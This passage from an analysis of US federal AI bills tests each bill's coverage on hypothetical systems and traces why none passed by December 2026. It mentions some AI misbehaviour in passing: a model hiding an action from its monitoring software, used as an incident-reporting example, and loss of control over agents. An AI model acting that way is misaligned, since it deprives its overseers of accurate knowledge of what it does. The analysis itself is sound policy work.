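| Sanders–Casar permanent ban | No | No | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Sanders–Casar temporary pause | No | No | No | Uncertain | Uncertain | Yes |

Only two bills in the table clearly cover any of the four smaller systems. The Thune–Klobuchar bill covers the grid controller, and the 2023 transparency bill covers the open model. Both bills lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025, and none of the table's bills from the 119th Congress clearly covers any of the four.

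### The résumé tool and the grid controller

Use-based categories are meant for systems like the résumé tool, but it may not count as a high-impact system even under the Thune–Klobuchar bill. The employer deploys it specifically to make hiring decisions, which is a listed use, but the tool must also pose a significant risk to safety or violate rights under the Constitution or federal law. It would qualify if it illegally rejected women, but probably not if it rejected good applicants at random, because losing a job opportunity is not obviously a safety risk.

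The reported text also defines "high-impact" twice. The second definition applies to guidelines that would help federal agencies oversee these systems. It leaves out rights under federal law, so an illegal hiring tool could require a report to the Secretary of Commerce without being covered by the guidelines. This looks like a drafting mistake.

Wyden's Algorithmic Accountability Act suits this case better, since it covers automated employment decisions without a separate risk condition.

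The grid controller is a critical-impact system under the Thune–Klobuchar bill, so the utility would have to assess it at least 30 days before using it, but the city-owned Los Angeles Department of Water and Power would not have to assess the same controller.

No other bill in the table covers the controller, although several mention this kind of harm. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill counts a threat to critical infrastructure as an adverse AI incident, but its program would apply only to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the controller was trained with a billionth of that.

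### The biology model and the open model

The biology model used a hundredth of the compute set by the Romney, Hawley–Blumenthal and FRONTIER thresholds. At the assumed prices, its training cost about $1.4 million, far below the Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold. The reporting threshold for biological models in Biden's executive order, 10^23 operations, would have covered it.

Both transparency bills might cover the model, depending on whether protein data counts as broad training data. Its maker could argue that proteins are one narrow kind of data. A regulator could reply that proteins from across the living world are diverse, and that people use the designs in medicine, farming and industry. The maker has the better argument, because sponsors usually mean text, images or similar material when they refer to foundation models. If the regulator won, the model would meet the 2023 bill's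 output threshold and the 2026 bill's capability trigger.

The superintelligence bill is uncertain for a different reason. Casar has listed help with designing biological weapons among the abilities his bill would ban, but it isn't clear whether one such ability is enough for a system to be banned. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders' office that ends its list of banned systems with "or systems that have dangerous abilities", which suggests that one is enough. The ban on superintelligence could then cover a specialized protein model that can't write text.

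The open model meets the definition in the 2023 transparency bill because it is general, widely used and good at a task that could threaten security. It also has enough downloads to meet the trigger in the 2026 bill, but that bill exempts "fully open-source" models, and it is unclear whether the exemption covers a model with public weights and secret training data.

The Kill Switch Act excludes the open model for three independent reasons. Its training cost about $42 million, its developer doesn't host it, and it earns almost nothing. If the developer had trained it with three and a half times as much compute, the total would have been 1.05 × 10^26 operations, and the Romney, Hawley–Blumenthal and FRONTIER definitions would all have applied at once. (For the Romney bill, American users would also need access to the model, as they do here.)

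### The flagship and the unreleased model

Most sponsors seem to have had a system like the flagship in mind. It meets every compute and audience threshold, and its developer is in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. At $2 per chip-hour, its training cost about $417 million. Even at 50 cents, the cost would be about $104 million, so the Kill Switch Act covers it at every price in the earlier table.

The Thune–Klobuchar bill would cover the flagship only if someone used it for a listed purpose, such as running the utility's part of the grid.

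The superintelligence ban would cover the flagship if it outperforms people in most domains or has a prohibited ability. It is unclear whether the pause would cover the flagship, because the model is already finished. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Sanders's office, says the permanent ban would apply to development and deployment, but it mentions only development when describing the pause. Under the pause, the company might therefore be able to keep selling the flagship while it stops work on a successor.

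The unreleased model is more powerful than the flagship, but it is less certain that the bills cover it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill applies because the model has passed the threshold and the company intends to sell it. The FRONTIER Act applies because employees already use the model in the company's business, which should count as use in commerce. If the reported figure is right, the pause would also stop the employees' work on the model.

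The result under the Romney bill depends on whether employees count as "users in the United States". The Kill Switch Act can be read in the same two ways here as in the Hugging Face breach. The company is a covered entity because of its flagship model, but it is unclear whether the shutdown duty extends to a model with no revenue.

The transparency bills have a similar problem. The company's flagship already makes it a covered entity. The 2023 bill directs the FTC to set standards for covered entities' foundation models but doesn't specify whether those include unreleased ones. The 2026 bill calls for information on each model "provided by the entity", which suggests that a model must have customers, but it also calls for requirements that apply "before commercial deployment". The company would most likely have to disclose something shortly before the launch, on a schedule set by the FTC.

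### Uses, models and companies

The differences in the table come largely from what each bill regulates and when its duties begin.

| Bill | What the definition selects | When duties begin | Whether the test works before the system exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thune–Klobuchar | A use | Before deployment, including internal use | Yes, once an organization has chosen the use |
| 2023 transparency bill | A model with an audience | In practice, after release | No |
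| Romney | A model | During training | For compute and design; access depends on plans |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | A model | After 10^26 operations, or possibly at the start of training | Yes |
| 2026 transparency bill | A model and its provider | Before commercial deployment | Only for the compute trigger |
| FRONTIER Act | A model, then the size of its developer | At training, with more duties for internal use and release | Yes |
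| Kill Switch Act | A product and its seller | The year after it earns enough revenue | For cost, but not revenue |
| Sanders–Casar ban | A capability | During development | No |
| Sanders–Casar pause | A model | Before training | Yes |

A bill that regulates particular uses of AI can cover one copy of a model but not an identical copy used for something else. Regulating the model itself lets a bill apply before the model is put to use, but a flagship model then faces the same rules whether it is used to write birthday cards or run a power grid.

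A bill that regulates developers may not cover an organization that buys a model. If the flagship's developer sold the model and all its records to a small nonprofit that had never trained a frontier model, the nonprofit might have no duties under the FRONTIER Act, which defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained such a model or begun to. The nonprofit would have duties under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which covers owners.

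The FRONTIER Act is the only one of the bills that expressly imposes duties at training, internal use and release. A large developer must file a disclosure statement before it may "develop" a frontier model. It must then summarize the risks of internal use, normally every three months, and publish a report when it releases the model.

A definition can also begin to cover a company after its deadline to comply has passed. Suppose a company launches a harmless chatbot trained with 10^24 operations and expects 2 million users. By the third month it has 12 million, so the 2026 transparency bill covers it, but the bill requires disclosure before commercial deployment, which has already happened. The FTC could give such companies a grace period. LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094* notes that the commission would have to give a company at least 14 days' notice before acting, which helps with enforcement but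 doesn't settle when the duty to disclose began.

A sensible rule would choose a test that suits the time when the earliest duty applies. A compute test works for duties during training. A revenue test works for a yearly fee, but it works poorly for a shutdown control that a company needs on the first day.

### If Congress enacted two of them

The Thune–Klobuchar definitions would work well with the FRONTIER Act's. If the utility replaced its controller with the flagship, it would assess the use and the developer would manage the model's risks. The Thune–Klobuchar bill would also require the developer to tell the utility about the model's known capabilities and limits, some of which would already be in the developer's FRONTIER Act report. Together, the bills would cover the grid controller, the flagship, the unreleased model and perhaps the résumé tool, but not the biology model or the open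 model.

A developer could use one system card, the technical description often released with a new model, to comply with both the 2026 transparency bill and the FRONTIER Act. The transparency bill requires the FTC to let companies publish the necessary information in a larger document, and that document could also serve as the report that the FRONTIER Act requires. The bills would not always cover the same companies. An eight-person firm that slightly modifies someone else's very large model may be a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act, but the FTC's compute trigger would count only the firm's own training.

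The FRONTIER Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would be more awkward to combine, even though both thresholds start at 10^26 operations. The Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the FRONTIER threshold to 5 × 10^26, which would exempt the flagship but not the unreleased model. The Hawley–Blumenthal threshold would stay at 10^26 until Congress approved a change, so the Energy Department could still test the flagship.

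The two bills also define "deploy" differently. The FRONTIER Act excludes giving a model to an outside laboratory mainly for evaluation, while the Hawley–Blumenthal bill counts providing access outside the developer's custody as deployment, with no exception for testing. If complying with the Energy Department's program meant waiting for its tests to finish, a company might have to delay the independent assessment that the FRONTIER Act requires. Letting the assessors work on the developer's own servers would probably avoid the problem, but adding the FRONTIER Act's exception to the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would be more reliable.

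The Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act would create overlapping emergency powers and reporting requirements. A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident to the Department of Homeland Security and 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to Commerce. Companies would have to report some events to only one department. For example, if a model hid a minor action from its monitoring software, the Kill Switch Act would require a report, but the FRONTIER Act would require one only if the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk or also counted as loss of control.

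After a serious incident, the Departments of Homeland Security and Commerce could both order a company to restrict the same model. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce first, which should reduce contradictory instructions. But a company that satisfied one department would still need the other to lift its order.

Those two acts can also differ on which models count as large. In the example, training a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations costs about $167 million. If the developer uses less precise arithmetic that runs twice as fast on the same chips, the cost falls to about $83 million. The number of operations doesn't change, so the model stays above the FRONTIER threshold but falls below the Kill Switch Act's cost threshold.

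The most serious conflict would be between the Sanders–Casar superintelligence ban and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The Energy Department might test the unreleased model and find that it is a superintelligence under the Sanders–Casar definition but not under the stricter Hawley–Blumenthal one. Prosecutors might then use the results against the company, which would have been required to take part in the test. If Congress wanted both laws, it would need one definition of superintelligence and a rule on whether test results could be used as evidence.

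### One threshold and the figures behind it

Four of the bills in the table use a threshold of 10^26 operations, either alone or with other conditions. So does the section on advanced AI in Blackburn's discussion draft. A shared threshold would let developers check one number against several laws, but the repetition isn't independent evidence that 10^26 is the right number, because each bill's figure comes from the executive order or from another bill.

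The Hawley–Blumenthal definition of "deploy" matches the Romney bill's word for word, apart from the name of the covered system. Both bills also count someone "taking steps to initiate a training run" as a developer. Adams and colleagues found that drafters of AI legislation often reuse definitions whole or with light changes, and that it is hard to see which assumptions come with them. The lack of an exception for outside testers may have carried over in this way. It causes less trouble in the Romney bill, which gives the government up to 90 days for a review, than in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which sets no deadline.

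The bills also depend on figures that only the developer knows exactly, namely how much compute it used, how much one model earned and how often people used it. Developers usually run the capability tests too. Under the Thune–Klobuchar bill, the employer with the résumé tool would make the initial judgment about its own risk.

Registration under the FRONTIER Act would not help the Under Secretary much in finding companies that had decided they were not covered. Only companies that considered themselves covered would register, and the disclosure statement requires a large developer's names, offices, owners and contacts, but not its training compute, revenue or spending. A simple improvement would be to require any company planning a training run above half the threshold to report it.

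The Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security check more effectively by subpoenaing documents and testimony, but the department would still need a reason to suspect a company.

The Romney bill would collect the most information from companies other than the AI developer. Large data centers would have to report their facilities, and sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing would have to record each foreign customer's name, its owners and where it will use the product. These records would help the government find a foreign company preparing a large training run, but they would not show how many operations the run used. The identity checks also would not apply to American customers.

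The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defers this problem to a plan for permanent oversight, which must include proposals for continuous, automated monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. If that monitoring worked, a compute threshold would be much easier to enforce than any of the other tests. The monitoring would also show the government companies' ordinary business in detail, so Congress would have to decide what could be recorded.

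### Published comparisons

The handbook by Adams and colleagues compares a broad range of legal AI definitions, though it has no separate entries on these bills. It groups definitions by the earlier definitions they derive from instead of applying them to examples. In its account, definitions based on automated decisions depend on a decision's effect and not on the technology behind it, which fits the Thune–Klobuchar results. The handbook also describes Europe's compute thresholds as a way to capture specific major companies. This agrees with the flagship column, where a size-based test almost always gives a "yes".

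Adams and colleagues warn that terms such as "developer" and "deployer" are often as important as the definition of AI. The table supports this. The FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act both borrow their definition of AI from a 2020 statute, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill uses very similar wording, but the three bills don't all treat the unreleased model the same way.

The shared definition predates ChatGPT and refers to predictions, recommendations and decisions, so it may not clearly cover generated material. According to the handbook, the spread of systems like ChatGPT led lawmakers to revise older definitions to cover such material clearly. The reported Thune–Klobuchar text accordingly adds "content". A company could argue that a chatbot's essay is not a prediction, but the argument is weak because a language model writes by predicting the next piece of text.

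Published accounts of individual bills don't always match the table. Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, says that the 2026 transparency bill covers providers that meet certain capability, scale or compute thresholds, which matches the table. LegisLetter's account of the same bill has the heading "Only the biggest models get covered", which is wrong for the capability trigger because it can apply to small models with few users.

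BABL AI's *Proposed AI Transparency Act Introduced by U.S. Representatives* describes the 2023 bill as targeting models trained on broad data with more than a billion parameters. That description alone would cover a harmless general model with enough users. The bill's text also requires the model to be good at tasks that could pose a serious risk, so the table's result for the open model depends on that model's skill at finding software flaws.

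## Why none of these bills has become law

By early December 2026, only one of these bills had made it out of committee, and neither chamber had held a floor vote on any of them.

| Bill | Furthest stage | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| S. 3312 (Thune–Klobuchar) | Committee report to the full Senate, December 18, 2024 | Lapsed January 3, 2025 |
| H.R. 6881 (2023 transparency bill) | Referral to House Energy and Commerce, December 22, 2023 | Lapsed January 3, 2025 |
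| S. 5616 (Romney) | Introduction, December 19, 2024 | Lapsed January 3, 2025 |
| S. 2938 (Hawley–Blumenthal) | Referral to Senate Commerce, September 29, 2025 | No committee vote on record; sponsors pressing for a vote on September 15, 2026 |
| H.R. 8094 (2026 transparency bill) | Referral to House Energy and Commerce, March 2026 | In committee in early August 2026; sponsors urging House leaders to advance it in September |
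| H.R. 9925 (FRONTIER Act) | Referral to two House committees, July 23, 2026 | Trahan still discussing a rewrite with Obernolte on December 4, 2026 |
| H.R. 9917 (AI Kill Switch Act) | Referral to House Homeland Security, July 2026 | In committee on November 26, 2026 |
| S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 (Sanders–Casar) | Introduction, September 23, 2026 | In committee after the November 2026 elections |

Congress has passed other laws about AI. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent, became law on May 19, 2025. On August 3, 2026, it was the only enacted law on the *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list kept by the law firm Steptoe. The act deals with a harm that is easy to describe, so its sponsors did not have to decide which AI systems count as powerful.

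Congress has, however, described advanced AI in a defense law. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, directs the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on AI more advanced than any existing system, including systems that approach or achieve artificial general intelligence. The description only sets the scope of the committee's study and places no duties on the companies that build such systems. Earlier defense acts also contain general definitions of AI.

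Lawmakers were still negotiating the next defense bill at the start of December 2026. According to Lau and colleagues, the AI language that lawmakers wanted to add concerned exports of advanced chips to China, and House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions. These would not define frontier AI or require its developers to test anything.

### The Senate talks of September 2026

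In 2026, Thune, now the Senate majority leader, and Klobuchar negotiated a new bill with Senator Ted Cruz (Republican, Texas), the chair of the Commerce Committee. This attempt came closer to a deal than any other that year, but it involved none of the bills in the table. On July 30, Klobuchar said that she and Thune would advance a bill on AI risks "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*). Cruz had planned a markup before the recess but canceled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation.

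In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. People familiar with the talks said his resignation was a large part of the motivation for the bill (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Klobuchar had promised a bill six weeks earlier, so the resignation more likely sped up the bill than inspired it. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week.

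The bill would have been much narrower than the one Thune and Klobuchar wrote in 2023. Cruz wrote on X that they were working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. The bill would have applied to models with the most advanced capabilities, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have such models. The bill would not have covered a bank's loan program, which the 2023 bill was meant to cover. The published accounts don't describe how the senators planned to identify the most advanced models, and no text was public in mid-September.

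The main obligation was a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could also demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable".

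A duty of care would go further than the FRONTIER Act's annual audit, which checks only whether a company followed its own framework. Even if a company did all the testing it had promised, the Secretary could argue that a reasonable developer would have tested for longer.

The senators were also considering giving the government the power to block the release of certain models. A company could challenge the government's decision in federal court, but the senators had not settled how much power the government would have. If the government could act before a judge ruled, a 30-day case would keep the model off the market for 30 days, whereas if it had to persuade a judge first, people could use the model in the meantime. The part of the measure dealing with the courts would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models.

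Within days, on September 9, Senator Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, raised concerns on X. Semafor's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) said the dispute was over how far to go, but still called the bill the most likely route to action that year. On September 14, Trump said the government already had adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies, which suggested he would not sign new rules.

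Everett (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by September 29. Cruz and Klobuchar both said there would be no committee action before the election. "I'm frustrated by that," Cruz said, adding that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the start of the new Congress.

Cantwell's own principles, released on October 7, give the federal government a role in testing, as the title of Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) indicates. According to Crowell & Moring, they would also require developers to promptly report incidents, including loss of control over autonomous agents and unsafe recursive self-improvement. This is a broader set of dangers than the biological and nuclear threats Cruz had named.

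According to an undated Newsquawk item relaying a Punchbowl report, Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put their agreement on hold (*US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*). Anthropic reportedly wanted the bill to require public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing injunction power. The report relies on unnamed sources, and the other reports suggest that Anthropic was at most one of several obstacles. By late November, Cruz was looking to the next Congress, where he hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, an Associated Press story).

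### Preemption of state law

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, has been the best-documented obstacle since 2025. Technology companies and many Republicans want one national rule, while most Democrats and safety groups don't want to give up state laws for a weaker federal one.

The first fight in Congress over state AI laws came in 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz tried to use Trump's tax bill to stop states from regulating AI for several years. His measure contained no frontier AI rules. White House advisers supported it, and companies including Microsoft and Meta had made it their top priority, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Opponents had included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate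 nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. The margin somewhat overstates how much senators agreed, because they often join the winning side once a result is clear.

The White House pushed for the AI moratorium again in that year's defense bill. "Both sides are kind of dug in," Thune said, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium pushed by White House*. The final bill left the moratorium out.

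Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft would set new federal rules for frontier developers and, in exchange, preempt state laws on the development of AI models for three years. State laws on the use of AI would remain in force. Trahan's office said the draft would preempt a California law on summaries of training data and "federalize" frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft does not distinguish between preempting a law and federalizing it.

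Safety groups immediately objected to preemption. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called it a "generational mistake" that would turn today's state rules into a federal ceiling, and his group ran advertisements against it in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state. The FRONTIER Act kept a version of preemption in July. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

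By November, Trahan had changed course and proposed to preempt only weaker state laws. Lieu has said he would reject federal standards that prevent states from setting stricter ones. But removing preemption could lose votes from members who want it. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, wrote that some members of Congress have "deep reservations" about any AI bill that doesn't constrain regulation at the state or federal level. His comments appear in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, a critical post by the blogger thezvi.

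Delay has made it harder to agree on a federal law that would replace state AI laws, because each new state law gives Democrats more to protect and companies another rule they would like to replace. California, for example, recently enacted SB 813, which requires a state agency to designate independent organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models. But each state law also increases the pressure for a federal one, so the delay doesn't favor only one side.

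Preemption explains much less about why the bills that lapsed in January 2025 failed. California's SB 53, the first of the major state frontier laws, was enacted later that year. When Romney and his colleagues introduced their bill, there was little state law on frontier AI to preempt.

### Committee jurisdiction

AI affects so many subjects that several committees can claim authority over a comprehensive bill. In 2024, a Senate working group led by Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, said AI did not fit neatly within any single committee's jurisdiction, according to a commentary in Fortune (2024). The group nevertheless left the drafting to the committees and, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024), favored separate bills over one large package. By December, Schumer said only that his talks with House Speaker Mike Johnson were continuing and might lead to action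 later.

Obernolte and Trahan's 269-page draft had the same problem. It also covered research funding, classrooms, worker training and cybersecurity, so as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The sponsors split it up. Eleven bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, Saxena reported, but none had reached the House floor by September 17. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped to recombine the bills for a vote in December.

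Splitting the draft let the less controversial parts advance, but the FRONTIER Act, which defines frontier models and places duties on developers, went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee and did not advance with the others. Combining proposals has not worked any better. Lieu and Obernolte's American Leadership in AI Act, introduced in April 2026, would package more than 20 earlier proposals but had not had a markup by late November.

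Still, jurisdiction can't explain most of the failures in the table. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Kill Switch Act and both transparency bills each went to one committee, whose chair could have scheduled a markup. The Thune–Klobuchar bill got through its committee and still failed. Committee boundaries can reasonably explain the delay to Obernolte and Trahan's package, but the smaller bills failed because the people in charge had other priorities or lacked an agreement.

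Democrats are considering a special committee on AI. In the House, Lieu and Representative Bill Foster (Democrat, Illinois) support one, and Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, has not ruled it out. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, John Hickenlooper (Democrat, Colorado) made a similar proposal, which Cruz said "makes no sense". Such a committee could settle who leads the discussion, but its bills would still go through the existing committees unless it gets the power to report legislation.

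### The White House and voluntary agreements

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements with AI companies. In June 2026, days before Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. In August, the White House shared the outline of a voluntary security framework with a few companies but did not publish the details. More than two dozen advocates asked for them, and a nonprofit sued.

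In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump, who has encouraged "self-policing". AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord relies largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, but leaves room for later regulation. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the accord sets no fines for violations.

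Trump's opposition can discourage senators from supporting a contested bill even before it reaches him, because they may anger colleagues or companies only for him to veto it. Trump's remarks on September 14 probably made a compromise less attractive for that reason, but they didn't end the talks. On the same day, Thune told reporters that Congress could put guardrails around the more serious threats without harming the country's position in the AI race.

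In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for AI legislation on subjects including child protection, electricity costs and intellectual property. It also discussed a deal with Senator Blackburn in which Congress would preempt some state AI laws and the White House would support her children's safety bills. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that factions within the White House disagreed about how broad the preemption should be. An interviewee in Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* thought a congressional framework could pass if Trump endorsed it.

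A likely veto is a serious obstacle to strict rules, but these bills could fail without one. Three of them lapsed while Joe Biden was president, even though his administration had asked Congress to act.

### Disagreement between companies and safety groups

By September 2026, large developers and safety groups both wanted federal rules, so their disagreements over the details mattered more. On September 9, OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote that the company was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. OpenAI also emailed congressional offices asking members to "act now". Representative Sam Liccardo (Democrat, California) said both sides already agreed on disclosure, transparency and outside auditing.

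Who sets the standards is a harder question. On September 16, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders with what they called the minimum for any federal framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026)). They asked for the following:

- The government, not the companies, sets binding and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent evaluators examine models before deployment, including internal deployment, and companies cannot opt out of audits.
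- Federal law acts as a floor, so states can add stronger rules.

The signatories included Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, so the coalition extended beyond the usual AI safety organizations. They cited the summer's incidents and whistleblower accounts as reasons not to rely on voluntary transparency.

As reported, the Senate proposal met these demands only in part. It would have let government auditors test products, which is close to the second demand. The duty of care was binding, but if the bill left "reasonable" undefined, companies would have been the first to decide what it required. Blocking state enforcement conflicted with the third demand, at least for the risks the bill covered.

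Even supporters of regulation can disagree widely, as they did over Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October. Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

Groups representing industry, civil society and labor opposed Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Dropping preemption would please the safety groups but lose some of the companies, while weakening the audits would have the opposite effect. Congress has passed other laws over industry objections. The groups' disagreement mattered mainly because the two parties were already divided on the same questions.

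### The calendar

The Romney bill was introduced 15 days before that Congress ended, which is enough to explain why it did not pass. Romney had expected trouble with his proposal. "It's unlikely this year because we move as slow as molasses," he said in June 2024, "particularly in an election year" (Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024)). He left the Senate when the bill lapsed.

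The 2026 bills had more time, but not much. Their sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act on July 23, shortly before the August recess and less than four months before the midterm elections. In September, Liccardo and 106 other House Democrats asked Johnson to cancel another recess and vote on AI safeguards.

Lieu argued on November 9 that Congress could still pass his bill in the lame-duck session. The Senate had time for other legislation that day, when it voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that also deals with the electricity costs of data centers. Time was therefore short partly because Republican leaders chose to use it for other bills. Democrats had little say in that choice because, as the minority party, they were "mostly blocked out on digital policy," according to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*.

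The Commerce Committee had held the Hawley–Blumenthal bill for more than eleven months by the time Congress returned from its August recess in 2026, so a lack of time does not explain why the bill has not become law either.

### How much the definitions mattered

Published accounts of the stalled talks and bills describe disputes over state law, the courts, who runs the tests and what companies must do. They don't name the definition of which AI is covered as the main obstacle. AP's list of leading proposals in December similarly includes federal safety standards, continuous evaluation, incident reporting and kill switches, but doesn't mention a disagreement over a threshold of 10^26 operations.

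Some documented objections concerned definitions. The Future of Life Institute criticized the Thune–Klobuchar bill's definition of "significant risk" and its omission of advanced general-purpose AI. The committee changed the definition but approved the bill without adding advanced general-purpose AI. There was also doubt about whether the Kill Switch Act covers incidents that begin in testing, but there is no sign that this kept the bill in committee.

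The clearest fight over a definition was about when the government could stop a model. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could do so only if there were a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. This definition of danger limits the government's power over the companies the draft covers, but does not determine which companies those are.

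Anything beyond these examples is inference, but coverage definitions may have been a minor obstacle. The sponsors of several frontier bills had settled on the same compute threshold. The safety coalition's letter didn't propose a definition of "advanced AI", which suggests that its members cared more about the strength of the rules. Definitions are also fairly easy to change in negotiations. A committee can raise a revenue threshold in an afternoon, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors rewrote their size tests in seven weeks.

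However, the lack of objections is weak evidence, because most of these bills never had a markup, where members would have to vote on whether a particular company is covered. Firms just above a threshold might have lobbied hard if a bill had looked likely to pass.

Definitions may also have mattered because, when a bill broadly preempts state law, a narrower federal definition leaves more developers unregulated. For example, a federal law could cover only developers of models trained on more than 10^26 operations but stop states from requiring audits of any AI developer. The start-up with the protein-design model trained on 10^24 operations would then have no audit duty under federal law, and its state could not impose one. Someone who opposes that bill because of preemption is partly objecting to its definition, even without mentioning it.

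Sponsors chose between use-based categories and compute thresholds partly because they disagreed about which harms deserve a federal law. A threshold of 10^26 operations does not address the concerns of a member who is mainly worried about unfair hiring software. This disagreement probably made it harder to build a coalition behind any single bill. But even if every sponsor had accepted the same definition in September 2026, they would still have had to settle preemption and the role of the courts, and Trump could have vetoed the result.

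### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers in November, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. In one exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

Several sponsors will have more influence in January. House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post. Cantwell, whose concerns helped slow the Senate talks, is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee. Beyer and Nathaniel Moran, who sponsored different bills in the table, are two of the three chairs of a new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws as a state senator, will join the House.

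The Democratic majority can schedule hearings and floor votes, which solves part of the calendar problem, but it is too small to pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even a united Democratic caucus would need four Republicans. Trump will still be president, and overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted. On current figures, that would require at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

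Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House's March framework. This could help with child safety or electricity costs, but it would help less with frontier AI because the priorities AP lists from that framework don't include catastrophic risk. Nat Purser of AVERI was more optimistic, seeing "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress" because the public is paying more attention and states are passing their own laws.

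Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Their proposals range from disclosure requirements to a permanent ban on superintelligence, and AP found no clear consensus in early December on which core ideas could be included in a final bill. Party leaders also hadn't decided whether to preempt state AI laws or create a new committee.

Any bill in the table that Congress has not enacted by January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Beyer and his new cosponsors took almost fifteen months to reintroduce the transparency bill after the first version lapsed.
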